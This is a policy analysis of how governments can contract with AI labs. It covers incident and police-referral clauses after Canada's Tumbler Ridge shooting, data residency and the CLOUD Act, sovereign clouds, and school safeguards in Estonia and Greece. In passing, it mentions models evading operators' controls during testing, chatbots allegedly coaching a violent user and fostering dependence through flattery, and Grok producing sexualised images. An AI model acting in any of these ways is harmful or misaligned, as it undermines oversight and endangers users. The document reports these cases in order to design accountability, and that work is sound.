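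The bill is still some way from becoming law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member who said the government estimates that the new commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to issue guidance. Even if the bill passed in March 2027, companies might not see the guidance until 2028.

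Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, notes that it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or another bill. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that the shooting exposed Parliament's failure to say what AI companies must do when they detect dangerous behaviour. Under C-34 in its present form, companies would receive advice but still decide for themselves what to do.

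### What moved OpenAI

Canada was not offering OpenAI a contract, a subsidy or land, so it had nothing to withhold. The company still sent written commitments within two days of a meeting where it had offered almost nothing new. Bad publicity and the threat of legislation are the most likely reasons. Both were strongest that week, when the deaths were recent and ministers were telling reporters they were disappointed.

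Ministers can't take credit for everything in the letter, though. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its referral criteria "several months ago", so at least some of that change probably came before the summons. The families did not sue until April, although OpenAI's lawyers must have expected the lawsuits in February.

This sort of pressure produced promises much faster than contract negotiations would have, but it was less effective at making the company prove it had kept them. After the letter arrived, Ottawa could only threaten legislation, and the bill it introduced contained no duty to refer anyone. A government also can't count on a scandal to create such pressure. If Canada had been paying OpenAI for software, it could have copied the letter into the contract and made a payment depend on the results.

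### Privacy and false alarms

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to a low threshold for mandatory reporting of chatbot conversations. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their email and report on it, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. That difference matters because a chatbot can encourage a violent user, but it is a better reason to change how the chatbot responds than to send more conversations to the police.

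*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in The Epoch Times, makes a related objection to section 51 of the bill, which requires a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or injure someone, or to commit suicide. The article argues that no system can find those conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones. This is correct, and people who write crime novels or study terrorism would have reason to worry. The article also warns of police review, but section 51 itself only requires the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires companies to search proactively for harmful content, which is hard to reconcile with section 51.

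False alarms are a problem even for an accurate system, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose 20 of a country's 10 million users are dangerous. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 18 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the lab sent them all to the police, more than 99% of the referrals would be mistaken, and officers would soon stop reading them.

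If human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless users and keep 90% of the dangerous ones, the police receive the names of about 116 people, 16 of whom are dangerous. One in seven is a workable rate for a police force, but officers still visit 100 people who did nothing wrong, some of whom may be ill and frightened. The police should therefore treat a referral as a reason to make inquiries, not as proof of a plan.

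OpenAI already scans conversations and has people review some of them, so a referral clause would not introduce monitoring for the first time. A state can limit the intrusion by applying the clause only to conversations the company has already flagged for its own reasons. It should also confirm that its privacy law allows the company to share them, because a contract cannot override that law.

### The incentive not to look

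A lab that must report the incidents it finds has a reason to detect fewer of them. It could raise the threshold at which its software flags a conversation, or log less of what its agents do during tests. Its report to the ministry would then show fewer incidents, even if the danger was the same or worse. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are the people who make money from them.

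A contract can weaken this incentive. The state should reserve penalties for late, incomplete or missing reports, rather than penalise a lab merely for having an incident. It should also ask how the lab looks for incidents. If a company flagged 4,000 violent conversations in one half-year and 300 in the next, the state needs to know whether the product became safer or the detector became less sensitive.

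Some independent checking is also necessary. A safety institute or privacy regulator could read a small sample of cases that the lab chose not to refer, with names removed. In Canada, such a sample might have included the June 2025 account, and someone outside OpenAI might have questioned the decision not to refer it while there was still time to act.

### Two reporting clauses

The following clause covers system failures and would suit a purchasing contract or a site agreement.

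1. **Incidents.** The Company reports any event in which one of its models, including a model still in testing, contributes to death, serious injury or major damage; enters a computer system without the owner's permission; or evades the controls its operators set. It also reports the theft of model weights, the use of a model in a serious crime, and any event that nearly caused such harm.
2. **Place.** The clause covers events that affect people or organisations in the country. It also covers events anywhere that involve a model the Government uses, or a test version of it.
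3. **First notice.** The Company notifies the Ministry's duty officer within 72 hours of having reason to believe that an incident occurred, or within 24 hours if people are in danger. The notice may be incomplete.
4. **Contents.** The notice names the model and describes the event, the known harm and whether the danger has passed. It gives the dates on which the event began, the Company discovered it and the Company told those affected. A full report on the cause and the repair follows within 30 days.
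5. **Copies.** When the Company reports an incident to any other government or regulator, it sends the Ministry a copy at the same time. If the law forbids this, it tells the Ministry that the report exists, where the law allows.
6. **Confidentiality.** The Ministry protects trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, as far as the law allows. It may publish a summary once the Company has repaired the fault, or after 90 days if that is sooner.
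7. **Good faith.** The Government does not withhold payment solely because of an incident that the Company reported fully and on time.

Labs are likely to resist the first paragraph most, because "evades the controls" could describe hundreds of small events in a week of testing. A reasonable compromise would let the lab report a monthly total for minor events, meaning those that stayed inside the test environment and harmed nobody. Labs should find the other paragraphs easier to accept. Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore already includes incident response, and New York will soon require the large labs to report within 72 hours anyway.

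Police referrals need a separate clause, with a different recipient and stricter privacy.

1. **Trigger.** The Company makes a referral when a trained reviewer, having read a conversation the Company has flagged, finds reasonable grounds to suspect that a user in the country may kill or seriously injure another person. The user need not have named a target, method or time.
2. **Deadline.** A reviewer reads a conversation flagged for violence within 24 hours. The Company calls the police at once if an attack seems imminent, and otherwise makes the referral within 24 hours of the reviewer's finding.
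3. **Decision.** Staff responsible for sales, publicity or government relations take no part in the decision. If a manager overrules a reviewer, the manager records the reasons and the Company keeps them for two years.
4. **Contents.** The Company sends the named police unit the user's identity and location, if known, the relevant passages and the reviewer's reasons. It sends nothing else without a legal order.
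5. **Return.** If a banned user opens another account, the Company reviews it within 24 hours of discovering it and tells the police if it has already referred that user.
6. **Privacy.** The Ministry receives no names or conversations. The police delete a referral after six months unless they have opened an investigation.
7. **Figures.** Every six months the Company publishes how many conversations it flagged for violence, how many its staff reviewed, how many accounts it banned and how many users it referred. The privacy regulator may examine a sample of the cases it did not refer, with names removed.
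8. **Monitoring.** This clause does not require the Company to scan more conversations than it already does. The Company gives the Ministry 30 days' notice before it scans fewer or raises the threshold for flagging them.

The third paragraph would be worth having even if the allegations against OpenAI's public-relations staff are false, because the company could use the resulting record to disprove them. The trigger would require little more than OpenAI says it already does. Referrals of users who threaten only themselves, and special protections for young users, need their own rules.

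An ordinary software contract would cover only civil servants' accounts. There is no evidence that the Tumbler Ridge attacker used a government account, so a police-referral clause limited to those accounts would have made no difference in that case. The clause has to state that it covers every ChatGPT or Claude user in the country.

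## Keeping data in the country

When a government buys an AI service, ministers often ask the lab to keep citizens' data inside the country. This is called data residency when a lab offers it and data localization when a state requires it. Either may cover only where the company stores data or also where it processes data, and a negotiator needs to know which.

### Following one prompt

Suppose a woman in Halifax asks a Canadian government chatbot whether her illness entitles her to a disability benefit. The government built the chatbot on OpenAI's models and chose Canada as its data region. The chatbot sends her question to OpenAI, whose systems check the government's account and pass the question to a model. The model then produces an answer on specialised chips called GPUs, a step known as inference. OpenAI stores data in Canada but does not offer inference there, so her question may leave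 the country for a short time. Any saved copy of the conversation stays in Canada.

By default, OpenAI logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse. To use the Canadian region, the government must get approval for a setting that keeps nearly all of this content out of the logs. OpenAI's staff can see some of the data the company stores. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI as saying it limits access to specialised contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. OpenAI does not train its models on this data unless the customer opts in.

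ChatGPT has separate terms. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* states that large organisations and universities can store their content in ten regions but can keep inference in only three: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Personal accounts get neither option, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* states that the company processes their users' data on servers outside Europe, including in the United States.

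| Step | Government chatbot, Canadian region | ChatGPT Enterprise in Europe, with both options | Personal ChatGPT account in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving conversations and files | Canada | Europe | May be in the United States |
| Running the model | May be abroad | Europe | May be in the United States |
| Extracting text from an uploaded PDF | May be abroad | May be abroad | May be in the United States |
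| Sign-in, billing and usage statistics | May be abroad | May be abroad | May be in the United States |
| Training future models | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in | Yes, unless the user opts out |

The last column matters for any deal that gives software directly to the public. Malta's citizens are getting personal ChatGPT Plus accounts. Unless Malta negotiated extra protections, their conversations may go to American servers and help train future models, while a Maltese civil servant's conversations on an Enterprise account would not be used for training.

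### Four different aims

Officials may want to keep data in the country to protect privacy, shield it from foreign courts, maintain continuity if someone cuts off the service, or improve safety. Local storage helps much more with some of these goals than with others.

Privacy depends mostly on who can read a conversation and how long the company keeps it. A local server makes it easier for the country's privacy regulator to inspect how the data is handled, but the woman in Halifax might gain more from a rule that deletes her question after a week. Local storage also makes it easier for the country's own police to obtain the data. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classifies the UAE as "not free". A critic of such a government may be safer if the server is abroad.

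Whether a government can keep using an AI service depends on where the model runs and who can switch it off. If OpenAI withdrew its service, a copy of the records kept in Canada would let officials carry on with another system, but the chatbot would stop working.

Local storage does almost nothing for model safety, because a model that gives dangerous advice will give it whether the server is in Texas or Ottawa. Residency can also make misuse harder to spot, because the Canadian setting removes most content from OpenAI's abuse logs and makes the customer responsible for its users' behaviour. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. For example, someone might split a request for help with a weapon into twenty harmless-looking questions.

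OpenAI's answer is a system called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026. Software looks for suspicious patterns in records that the customer stores itself or encrypts with its own key. OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity but don't see the conversation. This protects privacy, but the ministry has to investigate each alert itself. It should keep its own logs, or it will have little evidence after an incident.

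### Why a US order can reach a server in Canada

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires companies that provide communication or remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States (text from govinfo). These companies probably include chatbot companies. The law settled a dispute over whether American investigators could demand emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland.

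Investigators still need a warrant or another valid legal order. But if OpenAI can retrieve a file from a Canadian server, an American court can order it to do so. A state can protect data from such an order only by changing who controls the data.

A company can fight an order, though its options depend on the country. If the country has a special data agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do, the Act lets the company ask a US court to cancel an order when complying would break that country's law, provided that the customer is a foreigner living abroad. Elsewhere the company has to rely on older and less certain arguments about conflicts between two countries' laws.

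At a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. "No," he replied, according to Kunert in The Register, "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before." A ministry should treat the legal risk as real, while recognising that Microsoft knew of no case in which it had materialised. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports on an analysts' guide that graded seven big cloud companies, none of which had an answer to the Act.

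A customer that holds the encryption key to its saved records can limit what the vendor can hand over in readable form. The key protects old conversations better than one in progress, because the model needs readable text to answer a question. Deletion is cheaper and often works just as well, since a court can't obtain deleted records.

### Vendor-run, partner-run and disconnected clouds

A government that wants more than ordinary data residency can pay for a "sovereign" cloud. Meinhardt and colleagues sort those offered by Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three tiers, according to who runs them, and report that they cost more and are harder to operate than ordinary clouds. The cost comparisons below are rough judgements.

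| Who runs it | Example | Cost | What still depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, with added controls | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep encryption keys elsewhere | Lowest: a surcharge and staff to manage the keys | Everything except the keys; US orders still apply |
| A local partner | Bleu, a French joint venture, runs a cloud on Microsoft's technology | Higher: a separate operator, staff and security certification | Software, updates and new features |
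| Cleared local staff, disconnected from the vendor's network | The Malaysian company DNeX operates systems built with Google | Highest: dedicated hardware, vetted staff and spare capacity | Chips, spare parts and new versions |

Partner-run clouds offer the most protection from foreign courts for the money, because a French company controls access to the data and American courts have much less power over that company. Only EU residents run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of the partner-run clouds.

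Disconnected systems protect best against a sudden shut-off because they can keep working without the vendor's network. But it is disputed how disconnected some of them are, and many European defence agencies may still be exposed to an American "kill switch".

In both the partner-run and disconnected tiers, a frontier lab would have to keep its model weights in a data center run by someone else, which it may refuse to do because the weights could be stolen. For an emergency service, a ministry may do better to run a weaker open-weight model on its own machines and buy the frontier model for everything else.

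### Stargate UAE

The UAE has gone further than any other country in hosting OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a computer cluster in Abu Dhabi that would use one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the cluster as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, for which the Emirati technology group G42 leads the consortium. G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle operate the cluster. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete by 8 December 2026.

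The United States asked for a lot in return. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States, and the White House announced that the UAE would fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. The UAE also promised to tighten its rules against passing American technology to others. The Nvidia chips needed American export approval, and when the Commerce Department approved a large shipment to G42 in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. The United States loosened its export controls in July 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). A later administration could tighten them again.

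OpenAI keeps control of its models wherever they run. In its security statement for partner countries, OpenAI says that no person or organisation gets access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It protects them with encryption and hardware security features, reviews the risks before each new deployment, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain places. The UAE therefore hosts the machines but cannot open the models on them, and OpenAI decides which models to send.

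So far, the newest models have reached in-country customers late. In late August 2026, ChatGPT customers who wanted inference inside the UAE could use only GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December. By October, OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and the smallest version of GPT-5.6. In November the whole GPT-5.6 family was available, but by then OpenAI was selling GPT-6 models elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't explain the delay in the terms, and it could be due to security, a shortage of chips or commercial priorities. A government that wants to test each model before adopting it may not mind waiting, but it should know about the delay before it signs.

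Hosting data at home also created a physical risk. Iran named the UAE campus as a target during its war with the United States and Israel. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the project (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). According to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), the new plan replaces the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area.

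A country with a dangerous neighbour may want a copy of its data abroad. Estonia, for example, keeps backups of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control. A strict localization rule would forbid this, so any such rule needs an exception for backups.

### Iceland offers its language

Iceland did the reverse of localization, sending language data abroad in exchange for access to OpenAI's models. From 2023, volunteers working with Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, helped improve GPT-4's Icelandic. With fewer than 400,000 people, Iceland had reason to worry that AI products would not support its language, and keeping Icelandic texts in the country would have made that more likely.

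Iceland's exchange is a sensible example for a small state to follow, as long as the state separates language data from personal records. Grammar exercises, old newspapers and parliamentary debates can go abroad with little risk if the state has the right to share them, but medical files should stay in the country. The state also has to settle its terms before it hands anything over, because a lab cannot easily remove data from a model it has already trained. The state should keep the right to give the same texts to rival labs. It could also ask the lab to run an agreed Icelandic test on every new model for, say, ten years and publish the scores, so that it would notice if the models' Icelandic got worse.

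### What trade law allows

A general localization law can breach a trade agreement. The CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, Japan and Singapore, forbids governments from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. A member can impose such a requirement for a legitimate public purpose, as long as it is not a disguised trade barrier and goes no further than necessary. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 contains a similar ban without that particular exception.

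In both agreements, these chapters do not cover government purchasing or information that a company holds or processes for a government. Canada could therefore require OpenAI to store the benefits chatbot's records in Canada. If Parliament passed a law requiring every chatbot company to store all its users' data in Canada, Canada might have to defend the law before a trade panel.

The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement generally forbids members to discriminate against one another's suppliers in the contracts it covers. A requirement to store records in Canada, which any company can meet, is therefore safer than a requirement to buy from a Canadian company. Lawyers should still check the storage requirement against the country's own trade agreements.

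A lawful condition can also attract diplomatic pressure. On 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act abroad and to raise it with their counterparts by 19 December (EconoTimes, 2026). *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that he warned that France's cloud certification and a draft EU law could bar American firms from some government contracts. An ordinary storage requirement is less likely to draw US objections, because American companies can meet it and already sell in-country storage.

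France has used procurement to protect public data anyway. A French Senate inquiry had found that the state failed to make good use of procurement to protect this data from the technology giants. In 2026 the Health Data Hub, a national medical research platform that had relied on Microsoft, chose the French company Scaleway after a tender, a speaker told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. France could make this switch because European companies offer good cloud storage, but it would have found a frontier model harder to replace.

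### Is it worth the bargaining power?

Labs readily agree to data residency because they already sell it. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced the first region in February 2025, and nine more followed by October. OpenAI charges ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers nothing extra for it. Customers who build their own services pay 10% more for eligible models released since March 2026, so a ministry spending €4 million a year on those models would pay another €400,000. If a lab asks for something in return for ordinary residency, officials can use its price list to show that it already offers this to other customers.

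Critics of localization have a good argument that, once a government asks for more than the standard product, a local system can use up money the lab would otherwise spend on safety conditions. Suppose a lab would accept terms that cost it up to €3 million, and a dedicated local system costs €2.5 million. That leaves €500,000 for the engineers who would support government testers and write incident reports. Ministers may still prefer the local system, because they can open a building on television and voters understand keeping data at home. The government could then have its citizens' data stored locally but lack independent evidence about the model that reads it.

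The best reply is that continuity is itself a safety concern. If a hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients and the model disappears overnight, people could die. Such a loss is plausible, since American export controls cut off the public's access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But this argument supports a narrower request than most localization plans contain. Storing records in the country would not have kept those models available. The hospital needs a working backup system and staff who have practised using it. For ordinary office work, a few days without an AI assistant would be only a nuisance, so the state can use its bargaining power on testing and reporting instead.

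### A data clause

The clause below suits a contract for a public service or for accounts that the state gives its citizens.

1. **Storage.** The Company stores all prompts, files and answers in the country, and the Ministry holds the encryption keys where the product allows it. The Ministry may keep backups in another country that it chooses.
2. **Processing.** An annex lists every step that takes place abroad, including inference, and names the country. The Company gives 60 days' notice before it changes the list.
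3. **Logs.** The Company deletes its misuse logs after 30 days, unless it is investigating a particular case or the law requires it to keep them. The Ministry keeps its own protected log for 12 months, and the Company tells it within 24 hours of any alert about serious misuse.
4. **Training.** The Company does not train models on this data. The same rule applies to accounts it gives citizens under this agreement. Any gift of language data needs a separate, published agreement.
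5. **Foreign orders.** If a foreign authority demands data, the Company first asks it to approach the Ministry. It notifies the Ministry before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this, and challenges the order where it has reasonable grounds. It discloses only what the order requires. Every six months it tells the Ministry how many orders it received, as far as the law allows.
6. **Continuity.** The Company gives 180 days' notice before it ends the service. If a government orders it to stop sooner, it tells the Ministry at once and keeps the stored records available for as long as the law permits. For services that protect life, the two sides test a fallback system every year.
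7. **Exit.** When the contract ends, the Company returns all records within 30 days in a format that other products can read. It deletes its own copies within another 30 days and confirms this in writing, listing anything the law obliges it to keep.

OpenAI's business terms already come close to meeting the paragraphs on storage and training, at least in the ten regions it offers. A state outside those regions could name a neighbouring one. OpenAI may object to extending the training rule to citizens' personal accounts, since it normally uses conversations from those accounts to improve its models. But a ministry bringing it a whole country of new users is in a good position to insist.

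The processing annex will probably take the most work. Labs move computing between sites to keep up with demand, and OpenAI's terms describe the exceptions only by example. A lab may prefer to list regions instead of countries, which is a reasonable compromise if the ministry mainly wants to know whether a prompt leaves the continent. The exceptions for secrecy in the paragraph on foreign orders are unavoidable, because no contract can authorise a company to disobey an American court.

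## Safeguards for minors

When a deal covers schools, a ministry has unusually strong control over the product because it decides whether pupils use it, which version they use, and from what age. A lab that wants a generation of pupils to learn on its software also has good reason to accept conditions before the first accounts open.

| Term | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | No accounts for pupils under 15 | Compare the accounts with school registers |
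| Separate school version | The app asks questions before it helps with an essay | Give it an agreed set of homework requests |
| No training on pupils' data | The ban covers prompts, files and answers | Require a signed yearly statement and let an auditor see the records |
| Limits on companionship and sexual content | The app refuses to play a pupil's girlfriend | Ask testers to get round the limits |
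| Crisis referral | The app gives the national helpline to a pupil who mentions suicide | Run scripted conversations in the local language |
| Teacher and parent controls | A teacher can switch the app off during a test | Try the controls in one school |
| Independent research | Researchers publish without the lab's consent | Read the research contract |
| Right to suspend | The ministry can close pupils' access the same day | Rehearse it during a school holiday |

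### Estonia changes ChatGPT before pupils get it

Estonia has negotiated several of these terms. Its AI Leap programme, launched in 2025, brings AI tools to upper secondary schools. The government planned from the start to run it through a foundation set up with private companies, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*.

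The ministry wanted to include a European chatbot. Riin Saadjärv, its head of education technology, says in The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that the ministry started negotiating with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product was not ready. The ministry reached agreements with OpenAI and Google instead. Both companies had to promise the government that they would not train their models on students' data, and they agreed on where to store the data.

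OpenAI first offered Estonia ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, and technical support. The pupils' app now behaves quite differently from ordinary ChatGPT. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make it ask pupils questions, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time.

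Apolitical reports that Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app's behaviour and that the programme continuously tests the app against them. For example, the app should ask pupils to explain their reasoning and prompt them to catch their own mistakes. It should also recognise warning signs in a conversation and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. Google supplied an adapted version of Gemini and signed the data terms, but the pupils' app is based on ChatGPT, so OpenAI made most of the known changes.

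Teachers got their accounts in August 2025. Pupils had to wait until late January 2026, partly because schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal teaching until the law changed in December. About 900 pupils tried the app in the meantime.

By May, OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT Edu reached over 20,000 Estonian students and 4,600 teachers. The student figure seems to count everyone who could use it. Apolitical puts the two eligible year groups at roughly 20,000 pupils, of whom 7,700 had activated accounts by March. Just under half of those 7,700 used the app each week, or less than a fifth of the eligible pupils.

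Nobody has yet published results on whether the pupils learn more. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and pupils' chat logs, and findings were due by the end of 2026. OpenAI is therefore helping to study its own product. In a November report on its school programmes, the company advised governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary by 박정환. Estonia's final results will be more convincing if the Tartu researchers were free to publish whatever they found.

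According to the same summary, the 182 pupils who answered rated the app 3.07 out of 5 on average. This suggests that many pupils will keep using ordinary chatbots. It doesn't necessarily mean the app is badly designed, because the sample is small and an app that makes pupils work will annoy some of them.

Schools also varied widely in how well they coped. *Tehisaru* (2026), published in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools. In some schools, people could not create an account or change a password. A safeguard that depends on a teacher adjusting the settings will not protect pupils in those schools, so the safest settings should be the default.

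The foundation commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's ethics centre, and AI Leap has summarised it. The assessment identifies 12 risks, including that schools may lack the means to meet their legal duties and that pupils may start treating AI as human and withdraw from other people. Work began in the week of 22 January 2026 and ended on 30 June, five months after pupils got access. The assessment can improve the second year, but it came too late to inform the decision to launch.

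### Rules in Greece, an announcement in El Salvador

Greece set out its safeguards in a joint ministerial decision in May 2026. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, secondary schools take part voluntarily and a trained teacher supervises the use of AI. Each school names a coordinator, assesses the privacy risks before introducing a tool, and has a procedure for harmful content. The rules also forbid fully automated grading and the profiling of pupils.

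Greek teachers at 20 pilot schools had begun training on ChatGPT Edu the previous autumn, so the rules came after the first stage of the programme. But any school that joins now must do its privacy assessment first, and Estonia should have done its risk assessment first too. The weakness of the Greek list is that most of the duties fall on schools, and none sets a standard that the app itself must meet.

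OpenAI's May 2026 figures for Kazakhstan cover only educators, more than 84,000 of whom had completed training. Starting with teachers gives a ministry time to write rules for children before pupils join.

In December 2025, El Salvador announced a much faster programme with Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The two sides also said they would develop frameworks for the responsible use of AI in classrooms, so the safeguards were still to be written when they announced the programme. Within a month, Grok was in trouble around the world.

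### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In early January 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Neither government had a partnership with xAI to suspend, but as regulators they could block Grok without one.

Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices that month demanding technical safeguards. It found from their replies that the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images, which helps a victim only after the image exists. The regulator therefore restricted access until X put effective safeguards in place.

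On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X confirmed it had added protections. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it was taking. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

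The blocks lasted 12 days in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. They came with a clear demand, and X changed the product while they were in force. X also faced investigations elsewhere and terrible publicity, so the change can't be credited to the blocks alone. Verification was weak, as both governments' announcements relied heavily on X's own account of what it had done. That month, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the restricted version of Grok on photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts. Those tests don't show what Grok would have done in Malaysia or Indonesia, but they are a good reason for a regulator to run its own test before it restores access.

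A school programme makes such a test easier to arrange. The ministry can agree the test and the pass mark with the lab in advance, and a suspension would affect pupils' accounts rather than a whole country's.

### How well the safety features work

Labs protect young people on their ordinary products mainly through age prediction, parental controls and crisis responses. Each of these helps but fails often enough that a ministry should ask for figures on how well it works.

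Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. OpenAI began using it widely in January 2026. ChatGPT applies stricter limits to users classified as minors, and adults who are misclassified can remove these limits by proving their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

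If that rate still held in a country with 500,000 teenage users, 60,000 of them would get the adult version. OpenAI could catch more of them by treating doubtful cases as minors, but it would then mistake more adults for minors. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 4 million adult users, 200,000 people would have to upload a selfie or an identity document, or accept a restricted product. Those documents can leak. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor.

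Parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. When OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, a Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. An alert about a troubling conversation took about a day to reach him. OpenAI may have reduced both problems since then. But the controls also depend on a parent knowing they exist, which is unlikely when a child is neglected.

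The best published figures on crisis responses come from OpenAI itself. In October 2025 the company reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as it should in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which a lonely teenager might well have.

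Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found worse results that summer when they posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to be harmful. That figure may not reflect typical use or current models, because the group chose dangerous topics such as self-harm and eating disorders and the model it tested is now several generations old. The method is more useful than the figure, since a ministry could repeat the test in its own language in a few days.

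The reliability of these features is now before the courts. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states, including Arizona, Iowa and Kansas, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general mainly claim that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, and they particularly emphasize what it told parents.

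The states describe the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of a façade of safety and point out that some guardrails are easy to get around. They accuse OpenAI of making users dependent through flattery and imitated emotion. They allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and without doing enough to find out whether users were children. Bernard and Hendrix note that Florida filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

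OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). It also said it would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can build real protections and still exaggerate how well they work. A ministry can avoid that dispute by writing the required success rate into its contract.

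### A school contract with penalties

In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, agreed with Microsoft on a set of school standards that each school district can add to its existing Microsoft contract. The AFT says a district can then end the agreement and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the standards.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) has some wording worth borrowing. It defines student data broadly enough to include prompts, the model's answers and anything the product remembers about a pupil. It bans training on this data, except to improve tools that detect dangers such as grooming or self-harm. On request, a senior officer must sign a yearly statement that the company has kept to the ban. Signing a false statement would be much riskier for that officer than making a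 vague promise on a website.

Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a summary for parents and teachers, includes a ban on AI companions. If the company does not fix a violation, the district's use of the AI is paused or ended.

The agreement has gaps. Microsoft may use data about how pupils use its tools to improve products once it has removed identifying details. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, warns that AI models can often work out who someone is from such data. In her example, a system could match a pupil's essay about a family quarrel on holiday in Maine with a teacher's request for help writing to a child whose parents are divorcing. The union was also negotiating with its own funders, since its training academy runs on $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

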